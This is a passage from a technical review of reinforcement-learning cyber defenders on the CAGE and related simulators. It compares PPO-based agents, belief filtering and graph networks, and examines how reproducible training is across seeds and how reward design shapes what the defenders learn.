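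| Defender | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134.03 | −972.43 | −3,112.20 |
| Random actions | −726.92 | −566.41 | −2,015.61 |
| Rule that only uses Restore | −184.34 | −192.63 | −823.89 |
| Organisers' PPO agent | −30.19 | −22.21 | −95.47 |
| Apple's hierarchical PPO | −17.72 | −57.89 | −120.15 |
| Apple's single tuned PPO | −17.04 | −22.82 | −73.44 |
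| Apple's ensemble of PPO ensembles | −11.50 | −19.45 | −57.14 |
| CARDIFF | −13.76 | −16.60 | −54.57 |

CARDIFF's loss over 100 steps thus equals 14 to 17 uses of Restore. The Restore rule shows why a defender needs some judgement. About 165 points of its loss came from the Sleep settings, where there was no attack to stop, presumably because it restored hosts after false alarms.

Only two ranked entries used a deep reinforcement learning algorithm other than PPO. One was a single agent trained with IMPALA, another actor-critic method, and the other was an ensemble of DQN variants. Over 100 steps against Meander, they lost about 55 and 68 points respectively, far more than most PPO entries. Against B-line they lost about 20 and 24, better than two of the single PPO agents. This is weak evidence that PPO itself made the difference, because each alternative algorithm had only one entry and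 different teams built the entries.

### Hierarchies or ensembles?

The Apple team's six entries, all of which used PPO, ranked differently. The strongest was an ensemble of ensembles, which came second in the competition. It contains 37 models in five groups. Each group votes on an action, and then the groups vote. The team's hierarchical agent came 14th, with a worse score than the organisers' PPO baseline.

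Kiely and colleagues count two different designs as hierarchical. CARDIFF divides the problem by attacker, so each of its policies learns a complete defence against one script. Apple's agent divides each decision between an upper policy that chooses the command and a lower policy that chooses the host. The 14th-placed agent did much worse than the others near the top of the hierarchical class. The Apple team compared only its own models, none of which had a specialist for each attacker. *Beyond CAGE* adds that its hierarchical agent might have done better with more tuning or a different training schedule.

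Dividing the problem by attacker suits this competition unusually well because there were only two active attacker scripts, and every team could train against both. Apple's ensemble, which doesn't need to identify the attacker, did better than CARDIFF against B-line at 50 and 100 steps, but CARDIFF won because of its results against Meander.

The entries ranked second to fifth were also close together. King and colleagues list the Apple ensemble at −56.90, followed by three specialist hierarchies from one team at −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46. When the Apple team tested its own ensemble, it got −57.14, which would have moved it down a place. The order of these four therefore means little, although CARDIFF's lead of more than two points is clearer.

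Voting takes more computation, but not enough to matter on a network this small. The 37-model ensemble took about 28 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.27 for the single tuned policy.

To see how much better a defender could do with perfect information, the Apple team trained PPO agents without false or missing alerts and assumed the agents knew which attacker they faced. These agents scored −54.73, almost the same as CARDIFF. A later method has beaten CARDIFF's score by about nine points, so that score was not as close to the limit as this comparison suggested.

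### What the leading agents do

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied two high-scoring agents, CARDIFF and Mindrake. Mindrake placed third, and its team had won the first CAGE challenge. The researchers ran each agent for 9,000 episodes and recorded the true state of every host as well as the actions, so they could check whether an action had any effect. Their results agreed with the official ranking, although they could not reproduce the exact scores.

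Mindrake defends mostly by placing decoys, while CARDIFF mostly analyses hosts and tries to remove the intruder. Both usually clear an intruder from a host within one or two steps of the exploit. Against the Sleep attacker, both do nothing at nearly every step.

Decoys work well under CAGE 2's rules. According to Kiely and colleagues, the defender can place one in a single step, while the attacker usually needs at least two to discover that the service is fake. Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker full control immediately. This often increased how frequently the attacker gained limited access, but the defender's score still benefits because CAGE 2 penalises only full control.

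CARDIFF's most common action, Remove, is much less effective. It made up about 56% of CARDIFF's actions, but it can work only on a host where the intruder has limited access, and Removes on such hosts were just 0.26% of all actions. Roughly one Remove in 200 could therefore have had any effect. Training did not correct this because Remove carries no penalty and the released version of CAGE 2 reported every Remove as a success. On a real network, constantly removing processes from healthy machines would interfere with users' work.

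Both agents also used Restore when a milder action might have been enough. About 65 to 70% of their Restores were on hosts where the intruder had only limited access, and Claypoole and colleagues argue that Remove would have worked equally well there without the one-point penalty. The agents were especially quick to restore enterprise servers, where the defender loses a point for each step that the intruder has full control.

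The attackers wasted many actions too. About 40% of their service scans targeted hosts they had already scanned, and 40 to 45% of their attempts to take full control targeted hosts they already controlled. They also repeated attacks that had just failed. Some of the defenders' success therefore depends on facing attackers that repeat useless actions.

Kiely and colleagues found that the top three agents in CAGE 2 achieved similar scores with quite different mixes of actions. CARDIFF used more decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the intruder in long ones. The Apple ensemble concentrated on one type of decoy against B-line, but used a wider range of decoys and more Restores against Meander.

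### Estimating the hidden state

CARDIFF's wasted Remove actions suggest that better information about the intruder's position could help. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) try to provide it with a method called BF-PPO. BF-PPO maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible network state given all the defender's past actions and observations. Maintaining an exact belief is infeasible because their model has around 10^39 states, and the computation needed for an update grows with the square of that number.

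BF-PPO approximates the belief with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess at the state, including the intruder's access to each host, the services and decoys running on it, and what the intruder has learned from scanning. The defender knows the starting state, so the first guess is correct. After every step, the filter builds a new set of particles.

1. It picks a particle at random from the previous set and puts a simulator into that state.
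2. It repeats the defender's latest action in the simulator and lets the simulated attacker move.
3. It compares the simulated observation with the one the defender actually received. If they match, it keeps the resulting state as a new particle, and otherwise it discards it.
4. It repeats these steps until the set is full.

As a simplified example of how this turns alerts into probabilities, suppose the intruder exploits a certain server in half of the simulated continuations, and an exploit triggers an alert 95% of the time. If no alert arrives, the filter discards 95% of the continuations with an exploit and keeps all of those without one. The server is then compromised in about 5% of the remaining continuations, and the next steps start from that mixture.

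BF-PPO picks one particle at random from the set and feeds it to the policy network as if it were the true state. Ordinary PPO trains the network on these inputs. In the example, the network would receive a state with a compromised server about one time in twenty.

The next table gives the average returns of BF-PPO and the competition results of CARDIFF.

| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 |
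|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF | −3.47 | −6.41 | −13.76 | −5.64 | −8.69 | −16.60 |
| BF-PPO | −3.42 | −6.24 | −12.82 | −4.22 | −6.92 | −11.56 |

BF-PPO's six averages add up to −45.18. About eight of the nine points it gains over CARDIFF come from its results against Meander, whose wandering path makes its position harder to predict. B-line takes nearly the same route every time, so a defender can predict its position fairly well without a filter.

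Le and Stadler also trained both methods themselves, with four seeds and 40,000 episodes per run. BF-PPO stayed ahead throughout and levelled off early, while CARDIFF was still improving at the end.

BF-PPO had one advantage in this comparison, because Le and Stadler trained a separate strategy for each attacker, whereas CARDIFF had to work out which attacker it faced. The filter also needs a simulator that reproduces both the network and the attacker's behaviour, and has to run it during the defence. CAGE 2 provides an exact simulator, but a company under attack would have at best a rough model of its own network and would know much less about the intruder, so the filter's guesses would be worse.

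BF-PPO also beat Apple's agents with perfect alerts, even though those agents had more information about the intruder. Apple's agents used mostly default settings, so their score was probably a poor estimate of the best possible score.

### Adjusting the reward during training

Two methods from 2026 leave the defender's observations alone and add a bonus to its reward during training. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, start from the fact that PPO discards every batch after using it, including the occasional excellent episode. Their method stores the agent's best episodes and counts how often each action occurs in the top ten. It then rewards actions that are more common there than in the agent's current behaviour. Before scaling, the bonus for an action is

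2 × (share in the best episodes − current share) / (share in the best episodes + current share)

If Restore makes up 6% of actions in the best episodes and 4% of current ones, the bonus is 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4. The method then scales this down to suit the size of the task's rewards. In the standard form, the bonus doesn't depend on the situation, so Restore gets the same bonus on a healthy host as on an infected one.

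Pham and colleagues tested the method mainly on Atari games, but they also added it to the CAGE 2 winner's PPO agent. Over 100 steps against B-line, the average return improved from −15.31 for their own baseline to −14.80, and the return improved across the seeds they tested. The gain is about half the penalty for one Restore action per episode, and both averages are worse than the −13.76 that CARDIFF achieved in the competition. Against Meander, there was no clear difference.

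The second method, *Ask the Expert*, gets its advice from a language model. During training, Martinez and colleagues periodically showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to 20 recent situations in which the intruder had just spread to a new host. The model recommended Analyse, Remove or Restore for particular hosts. PPO still chose every action, but received a bonus of up to 0.01 points when its choice on a newly infected host fitted the advice. The finished defender runs without the language model, which Martinez and colleagues considered too slow and too risky to use during an attack.

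| Training steps | Attacker | PPO alone | PPO with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | B-line | −89.7 | −61.3 |
| 100,000 | Meander | −139.9 | −98.8 |
| 300,000 | B-line | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| 300,000 | Meander | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice helped most early in training, when the agent was still learning which actions are useful. By the end, the two versions' scores against Meander differed by less than two points, in evaluations of only 20 episodes each. Both versions scored worse than CARDIFF and BF-PPO, but they trained for only 300,000 steps, compared with 4 million in each of Le and Stadler's runs. These results support using a language model to shorten training, but they don't show whether its advice would improve a fully trained defender.

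### KEEP on CAGE 4

CAGE 4 changes the number of hosts from episode to episode, which is awkward for a policy network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs. KEEP, the defender that King and colleagues entered, instead uses a graph neural network, with hosts as nodes and the communication between them as edges. Each layer updates a node's description by averaging it with those of its neighbours and applying a learned transformation. After two layers, a host's description includes information from hosts up to two connections away.

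KEEP then applies the same small neural network to each host's description to score every action on that host. A softmax turns all the scores into one set of probabilities. If the computer network gains a host, the list of scores gets longer, and no retraining is needed. KEEP scores the decision to block or allow traffic between two nodes in a similar way, using both nodes' descriptions.

KEEP also computes a summary of the whole graph, using learned weights for each host, and adds it to every host's description because information about nearby hosts alone does not reveal more urgent activity elsewhere. Five copies of this design, each trained independently with PPO, defend the five parts of the CAGE 4 network. The copy defending the largest part learned to analyse hosts often, while the other four concentrated on firewall rules.

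KEEP scored −193.68 and came fifth overall, the best result among entries that did not rely on hand-written rules. The organisers named the changing layout as the main difficulty for the other learning teams, which supports the choice of a graph. The design is slightly weaker on a fixed network, since the same kind of agent scored −60.14 on CAGE 2, somewhat behind CARDIFF.

### H-MARL Expert on CAGE 4

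In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) reached a score of −129.53 with H-MARL Expert. Each of its five agents has two policies trained with PPO. Investigate looks for signs of an intruder, and Recover selects a host and either removes the malware or restores the whole machine. Under a fixed rule, the agent uses Recover if there is evidence that a host is compromised and Investigate otherwise.

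The rule depends on evidence, so Singh and colleagues added to what their agents observe. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, but their agents remember it until they have dealt with it. The agents also record malicious files found by Analyse and any contact with a decoy. They tested these additions on ordinary PPO agents without a hierarchy. Remembering alerts improved the reward by 12%, the file evidence by a further 42%, and the decoy evidence by another 11%.

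All the systems that Singh and colleagues compared had these extended observations, so the next table shows the effect of the hierarchy without that of better information.

| System | How it chooses between investigating and recovering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, separate value networks | One policy per agent learns everything | −179.80 |
| Ordinary PPO, value network with the true state | One policy per agent learns everything | −245.66 |
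| H-MARL Collective | Learns the choice and both policies together | −237.61 |
| H-MARL Meta | Learns the choice after training both policies | −181.62 |
| H-MARL Expert | Follows the fixed rule | −129.53 |

The fixed rule accounts for most of the improvement. When PPO learned the choice itself, as in H-MARL Meta, it did no better than ordinary PPO, and learning everything at once did much worse. However, the final stage of H-MARL Meta's training was three to five times faster than training an ordinary policy from scratch.

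The second row suggests that giving the value network too much information can hurt performance. Agents whose value network had access to the true state during training scored higher than the other ordinary PPO agents in training, but worse in the final evaluation. Singh and colleagues suggest that the individual policies, which received only local observations, could not use the extra information the value network had.

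The rule is also limited because it never blocks traffic. Blocking stops legitimate users from working, and there is no simple condition under which it is always right. Singh and colleagues tried adding a third policy for traffic control. When there was no sign of compromise, the rule called this policy at random a quarter of the time. Training became unstable, and H-MARL Meta's learned selector did better.

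H-MARL Expert gains much of its advantage by disturbing fewer healthy hosts. In an average episode, it cleaned 6.1 infected hosts and 2.2 healthy ones, while the ordinary PPO agents with separate value networks cleaned 10.5 infected hosts and 28.0 healthy ones. The proportion of hosts free of intruders was similar, at 81% for H-MARL Expert and 77% for ordinary PPO. H-MARL Meta also kept 77% of hosts free of intruders and had almost the same return as ordinary PPO, but it cleaned only 3.7 healthy hosts per episode.

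The 64-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be due to luck in the test episodes. H-MARL Expert's returns had a standard deviation of 44.6 over 100 episodes, which implies a standard error of about 4.5 points. Rice and colleagues reran both released agents and came within three points of each published score, though they question how much one can learn about the defence from such scores.

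### Rules and tree search

Learned defenders have a mixed record against hand-written rules. On CAGE 2, even the organisers' PPO baseline lost far fewer points than a crude rule that only restored hosts. CAGE 4 was a fairer comparison because it included carefully written rules, and the rule-based entries won. CARDIFF and H-MARL Expert combine the two approaches, using a simple rule to select a policy and PPO to learn the detailed decisions.

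Tree search avoids much of the training but has to plan during the attack, which is why the CAGE 2 entry ran so slowly. Researchers have since built a tree-search defender for CAGE 2 that uses a causal model of how actions and events on the network affect one another. Le and Stadler left it out of their comparison because it plans during the episode, whereas BF-PPO learns its policy beforehand. A newer tree-search agent has a CAGE 4 score, but Rice and colleagues found that published CAGE 4 comparisons omit details needed to compare scores, such as the defender's version and how it sampled its actions.

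## Does repeating the training give an equally good defender?

Repeating the training often does not give an equally good defender. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP, the graph-based CAGE 4 defender, three times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random draws. The resulting policies scored about −190, −219 and −317. The best policy matched the released version of KEEP, and the worst lost about 125 points more per episode.

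A PPO result may be hard to repeat partly because results differ between seeds. A run can also reach a good policy and then lose it, so the result depends on when training stops. Changing a setting of the algorithm, such as the learning rate, can alter the outcome even if the seeds stay the same.

### Why the seed matters

The seed determines the neural network's initial weights, the actions the agent samples, and chance events in the simulated computer network. Because a PPO agent gathers its own training data, early chance events also affect the data it learns from later. If a defender places its first few decoys too late to help, it learns to place fewer of them and so has little chance to find out that decoys can be useful.

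In theory, some variation between training runs is unavoidable. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that a method that converges quickly when it knows the exact gradient must have some chance of never reaching the best policy when it learns from samples. This holds even for a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks from one list of actions and the situation never changes. The paper counts PPO and TRPO among the methods built on this fast approach, and concludes that their users will always need to try several seeds.

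Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had already documented the problem on simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at 0.0016. They also found that PPO's average return on a hopping robot was 2,790 when the network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units. Despite the clipping, the larger network's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence.

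Performance also depends on programming details. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details that appear only in the code or as side remarks in papers. Two programs that implement "PPO" may therefore perform quite differently.

### Changing one setting in MiniCAGE

To test how settings affect a network defender, McFadden and colleagues trained PPO from Stable-Baselines3 on MiniCAGE with its default settings, and then with a different learning rate, discount factor or clipping range. They trained each of the four versions 20 times, for 2.5 million steps per run.

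The default version and the one with different clipping had roughly levelled off by 2.0 to 2.5 million steps, and their runs varied little. The versions with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training ended, and their runs varied more. Some of the large differences in final performance may therefore reflect how fast each version learns. Comparing the versions at a single cut-off cannot show whether a setting learns slowly or leads to a worse policy.

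The experiment also shows how a lucky run can mislead. At 500,000 steps, the version with the changed learning rate would have looked second-best if it had scored at the top of its 95% confidence interval, although its average placed it lower. A single run can score even higher, because the interval is for the average of 20 runs. If the runs follow a bell curve, the 95% range for individual runs is more than four times as wide.

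Even this study is slightly ambiguous about its baseline settings. In the text, the baseline uses the Stable-Baselines3 defaults, but the table lists six passes through each batch, and the library's default is ten. Someone repeating the experiment from the text alone would train a slightly different agent.

### Losing a good policy during training

In *CyberWorld*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained the standard PPO defender from another simulator, CyberWheel, on a 15-host network against four attack scripts, with three seeds for each. The defender places decoys, and the researchers compared it with a simple rule that places decoys and then stops. Only 5 of the 12 PPO runs beat the rule within 3.2 million steps. Against one attack script, only one of the three seeds beat it, and against another, none did.

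Some of the failed runs may have needed more training. On a 25-host network, all 12 runs eventually beat the rule, but at least one took more than 3.2 million steps.

On the 15-host network, PPO defenders that beat the rule at least once scored above it in only 39% to 56% of later evaluations, depending on the attacker.

A version of PPO with a graph neural network lost its gains more sharply. In 11 of 12 runs, its average return over ten episodes exceeded the rule's score at some point, typically within the first 26,000 steps, so a paper that reported only the first success would have counted 11 good defenders. Over the last 200 episodes, however, its median return was −3,700 against two of the attackers and zero against the other two, where doing nothing also scores zero. The agents kept placing more decoys than permitted, which carries a heavy penalty. These runs lasted only 52,500 steps,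 so longer training might have corrected the behaviour.

### Retraining KEEP

Before retraining KEEP, Rice and colleagues examined the training program that its developers had released. They found four faults, which they handled as follows.

| Fault in the released trainer | Consequence | New training runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 parallel simulations share one seed and restart from the same copies at every update | The agent practises on a single network layout | Fresh layouts at every update |
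| The processes that draw the agent's actions have no fixed seed | Nobody can repeat a run exactly | Fixed seeds |
| The memory has room for five episodes but receives 25 | The learner ignores 20 of every 25 episodes | Still five per update, without generating the other 20 |
| The policy network is slightly smaller than the released one | The program builds a different agent | Network of the released size |

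The length of training was also uncertain. KEEP's paper describes a million episodes of 100 steps, while the trainer defaults to 500,000 episodes of 500 steps. Rice and colleagues stopped at around 50,000 episodes, or 2,000 updates of 25 episodes each, because a comment in the code says improvement ends there. The next table shows the average returns during training. The last row averages four evaluations of each policy, and the other rows use one.

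| Updates | Seed 4101 | Seed 4102 | Seed 4103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −482.58 | −354.73 | −423.98 |
| 800 | −336.11 | −341.08 | −399.40 |
| 1,200 | −371.37 | −286.33 | −360.14 |
| 1,600 | −360.36 | −223.98 | −221.64 |
| 2,000 | −316.72 | −218.71 | −189.97 |

The released policy averages −191.34, a score the repaired procedure can reach. Random variation in evaluation explains little of the 127-point spread between seeds, because the 95% interval for the released policy's score is only about 22 points wide.

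Early results were a poor guide to the final ones. Seed 4103 was well behind the others at 800 updates but finished best, while seed 4101 narrowly led at that point and finished last. Seeds 4101 and 4103 were still changing when training stopped, so part of the final spread may come from differences in how fast the runs learned. Seed 4102 had levelled off about 27 points short of the released policy.

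Rice and colleagues did further runs to test how much the faults had mattered. An agent trained on seed 4101 with the single fixed layout restored was 18 to 48 points ahead of the repaired version at all four earlier checkpoints, but finished 70 points behind it. They also let the learner use all 25 episodes in each update, stopping after 400 updates to keep the total number of episodes the same. This improved the final score on seed 4101 from −317 to −254, but made no clear difference on seed 4102 (−224 compared with −219). Neither repair therefore had an effect that a single training run could reliably measure.

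KEEP's trainer also skips the agent while a long action such as Restore is in progress, a design choice that the recipe does not mention. The alternative is to let the agent choose an action at every step, even though the simulator ignores choices made during a long action. Rice and colleagues compared the two methods on four seeds, giving both the same initial weights and simulated networks for each seed. They then scored all the agents with skipping switched on.

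| Updates | Average return when trained with skipping | Average return when trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,210.5 | −997.7 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 |

Training without skipping was ahead on all four seeds at 100 updates and behind on all four from 200 onwards, so stopping the comparison at 100 updates would have favoured the method that later fell behind. The agreement between seeds is encouraging but limited evidence, since if the two methods were equally good, all four seeds would still favour the same one about one time in eight.

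Extra training can also improve or worsen a finished policy. Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP policy against a more aggressive attacker, using three seeds. Against that attacker, one of the resulting versions scored an average of 70 points higher than the released policy, and the other two scored 52 and 124 points lower. Against a still more damaging attacker, all three scored higher on average, by 26 to 109 points, but the evaluations were too noisy to rank them.

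*Trident* (2026), which tests attacks on learned defenders, reports more success retraining KEEP, with a score of −202.34, close to that of the released policy. The reported spread of only 1.42 points comes from three evaluations of the same retrained policy, so it doesn't show how a second retraining would turn out.

### How often security papers check

McFadden and colleagues also checked how common these problems are in 66 security papers published from 2018 to 2025. They selected these from 1,603 search results by keeping papers from leading venues or with more than ten citations a year, then removing those that were off-topic. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 pitfalls, which ranged from modelling the task to deploying the agent. They agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements and settled the rest by discussion, giving papers the benefit of the doubt. Every paper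 had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

Three of the pitfalls concern training.

| What the paper should provide | Missing | Partly provided | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that training had converged | 28 (42.4%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) |
| Analysis of variance across several runs | 38 (57.6%) | 6 (9.1%) | 22 (33.3%) |
| The algorithm's settings (hyperparameters) | 21 (31.8%) | 24 (36.4%) | 21 (31.8%) |

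Of the surveyed papers, 71.2% did not fully show convergence, and 66.7% did not adequately examine variance. The survey's figure of 31.8% for hyperparameters counts only papers that reported none. Adding those that reported only some raises it to 68.2%, so the three pitfalls are about equally common.

These figures describe missing evidence, and a policy may have converged even if its paper has no training curve. The survey also covers deep reinforcement learning in general, so the percentages do not measure PPO's reliability. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence, and the survey excluded multi-agent work, which rules out research on CAGE 4's defending teams.

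Some papers on CAGE 4 do show their training curves. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), the curves for ordinary PPO agents levelled off after about 300,000 steps, and training continued to about a million. Two of the new KEEP runs were still changing after 5 million steps. A training length that suits one agent may therefore be far too short for another, even on the same benchmark.

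### What one, five or 20 runs can show

If a developer releases a policy from a single training run, others can test it on enough episodes to establish whether it is good. They can also rank it against other released policies without knowing how typical it is of its training method. The CAGE competitions ranked submitted policies this way. But a single run cannot show that one training method is better than another, because it gives no information about how much results vary between runs.

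KEEP's three new scores, which average −242 with a standard deviation of 66 points, give a rough idea of how many runs would be enough. The table below shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more runs, assuming future runs vary by the same amount and follow a bell curve. The last column gives the chance that a failure affecting one run in ten never appears in a set of runs.

| Training runs | 95% margin around the average | Chance of missing a one-in-ten failure |
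|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be estimated | 90% |
| 3 | ±165 points | 73% |
| 5 | ±83 points | 59% |
| 20 | ±31 points | 12% |

The published scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert are 64 points apart. If both methods varied this much, five runs of each would leave a margin of about ±97 points on the difference between their averages, too wide to tell which method is better. Twenty runs of each would reduce the margin to about ±43. These estimates are rough, because three runs are very few for measuring a standard deviation and nobody has published similar retraining runs for H-MARL Expert.

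Comparing averages without any margin is worse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons based on five runs per Atari game would make a useless change look beneficial about half the time. This is expected, because one of two equally good methods nearly always has the higher average.

Choosing the best of several training runs biases the reported score upward. With a standard deviation of 66 points, the best of five runs would on average score about 77 points above the method's true mean. KEEP's repository does not record how its developers chose the released policy, so that policy's score may be typical of their runs or the best of many.

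An organisation that needs only one defender could train 20 with different seeds, test them all on fresh episodes and keep the best. The main drawback of the variation between seeds would then be the extra computing time. This works only if the tests resemble the attacks the defender will face, and the organisation would have to repeat the process whenever it retrained the defender for a changed network.

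McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs and encourage 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They also suggest reporting a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the average of the worst tenth of runs. Agarwal and colleagues instead proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms less sensitive to outliers, but in security the discarded runs include the defenders most likely to let an intruder through.

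## Does a higher training reward mean a better protected network?

A higher training reward does not necessarily mean a better protected network. Bates and colleagues trained PPO defenders in Yawning Titan with a reward that penalised them only when the attacker controlled every node. In one setting, the defenders averaged a return of 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes in networks that averaged 17.4. Kiely and colleagues, who organised CAGE 2, took a consistently higher reward as the sign of a more effective policy, which is true only if the reward reflects what the organisation wants and the simulator records what the attacker did.

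### Penalty tables as exchange rates

A dense reward gives the agent a meaningful number at almost every step, while a sparse reward is zero except in a few situations. The standard CAGE 2 reward is dense. It adds up penalties for different things, so it also sets how much each one counts relative to the others. For example, one Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps with an infected user machine.

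Some of the other penalties are oddly weighted. Bates and colleagues point out that an intruder on an enterprise server loses the defender 1 point per step, the same as an intruder on the operational server, who is much closer to causing the 10-point disruption. An ordinary operational host loses only 0.1 points, the same as a user machine, even though it is closer to the target. Hicks and colleagues warn that a reward can also score restoring a user's machine the same as restoring an operational server. The Restore penalty also matters in CAGE 4, where Rice and colleagues attribute 41.4% of KEEP's loss to it.

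These rates affect what a defender learns. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained on the standard reward restored enterprise hosts 57 times per 100-step episode and user machines only 16 times. The attacker needs the user machines to reach the servers, so leaving those machines infected makes later attacks possible.

Designers can also change a rate deliberately. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model rewrote CyberWheel's reward table to make the defender more proactive. One version penalised placing decoys much less than the experts' original did.

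### Intrusions that leave no trace in the reward

Suppose an attacker controls nodes A and B at the start of a step, then takes node C, and the defender restores C before the step ends. With a reward of −1 per compromised node, the defender receives −2, and the next observation shows A and B as compromised. The reward and observation would have been the same if the attacker had done nothing and the defender had restored a healthy C.

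To tell these cases apart, Bates and colleagues introduced the ground-truth score. It counts compromised nodes twice, once during the step and once at the end, and takes the larger number:

score = max(compromised nodes during the step, compromised nodes at the end)

In the example, the score is max(3, 2) = 3 if the attacker took C and max(2, 2) = 2 if it did nothing. A lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on the training reward, so it can be used to compare defenders trained with different rewards.

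The score requires the simulator's internal state, which nobody has on a live network. It also counts an office laptop and a critical server equally, and leaves out the disruption the defender causes.

### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions. *Less is more?* (2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, had compared three.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
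|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for most actions | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

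The Yawning Titan networks were simple chains of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. The attacker entered at a fixed node and attacked in 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and rule for who moves first, the researchers trained PPO 25 times and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes.

The next table shows the average number of compromised nodes per step, averaged over the three rules for who moves first.

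| Reward | 2 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.58 | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 9.75 | 2.69 |
| Complex dense negative | 0.85 | see below | 4.03 | 8.46 | 16.06 | 6.21 |
| Dense negative | 0.98 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 8.19 | 17.78 | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | 1.19 | 3.59 | 7.47 | 12.43 | 26.76 | 10.29 |

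The paper gives 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex dense reward on the five-node network, which is impossible. A value of about 1.7 would fit the overall average of 6.21. The main result does not depend on this number, because the plain dense reward did about as badly overall.

The two best sparse rewards have a clear advantage on larger networks. When the attacker moved first on 50 nodes, all 25 runs with each of these rewards reached the best possible score, an average of 0.9 compromised nodes. The attacker took one node in 90% of steps, and the defender restored it immediately. No run with a dense reward reached this score, and the dense-reward averages were 12.5 and 10.1 nodes.

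Restoring each node as soon as it is compromised leaves none compromised at the end of the step, so this policy also earns the best possible return under the plain dense reward. That reward therefore set the right goal here, but PPO failed to learn the policy.

The winning policy would be hard to accept on a real network. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with either of the two best sparse rewards used Restore in all 100 steps of an episode. Neither the sparse rewards nor the ground-truth score includes a penalty for this.

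### Why a clean start helps

No node is compromised at the start of an episode, so even an untrained agent earns points under the sparse positive reward until the first intrusion. If it then restores the right node by chance, it earns points again. PPO can therefore learn early in training which actions keep the network uncompromised.

The sparse negative reward gives the agent less and less to learn from. Once the agent can keep a single node clean, it receives no more penalties, so the reward does not train it to protect the others. This explains why the agent earned a perfect return with more than half of the nodes compromised.

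The clean start is also a limitation. If an intruder were already on 20 machines, the defender might have to clean them all before it earned its first point. Bates and colleagues say that sparse rewards work well partly because episodes begin in or near the goal state, and do not claim that such rewards are always better. Hicks and colleagues suggest training on small networks first, then enlarging them, which might make the first rewards easier to reach.

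The researchers also checked whether the advantage came from positive numbers. On ten nodes, they subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other earned −1. When the attacker moved first, all 25 runs still reached the best score. Agents trained with a dense reward that used positive numbers averaged 1.64 compromised nodes, compared with 0.90 for those trained with the sparse positive reward.

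A wider test of such shifts revealed a problem specific to the PPO implementation. Stable-Baselines3 limits the combined size of the policy and value updates, separately from its clipping of the probability ratio, so large errors in the value network's predictions shrink the policy's updates. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanently compromised computer network has a value of 0 under the original sparse reward but −100 under the shifted one. An untrained value network's predictions start much closer to 0, so its errors are larger under the shifted reward. When the researchers gave the policy and value networks separate limits and tuned some settings, the shift mattered much less.

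Reward scale may also explain some of the dense rewards' poor results, because a permanently compromised 50-node network has a value of −5,000 under the plain dense reward. The tests shifted rewards up or down but did not scale them down, so they cannot rule out this effect. An earlier study by the same researchers tried rescaling rewards in CAGE, but the results were inconclusive.

### Is training more reliable too?

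Bates and colleagues also measured how steadily the agents learned and how badly they could fail.

- Dispersion across time measures how unsteady a training run is. It uses the change in average return from one evaluation to the next and averages the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) over a sliding window.
- Dispersion across runs measures how much repeated training runs differ. It uses each run's average return over the last 20% of training, rescales these averages and takes their interquartile range.
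- Worst-case risk, or conditional value at risk, is the average result in the worst 5% of evaluation episodes. With 1,000 episodes, it averages the 50 with the most compromised nodes.

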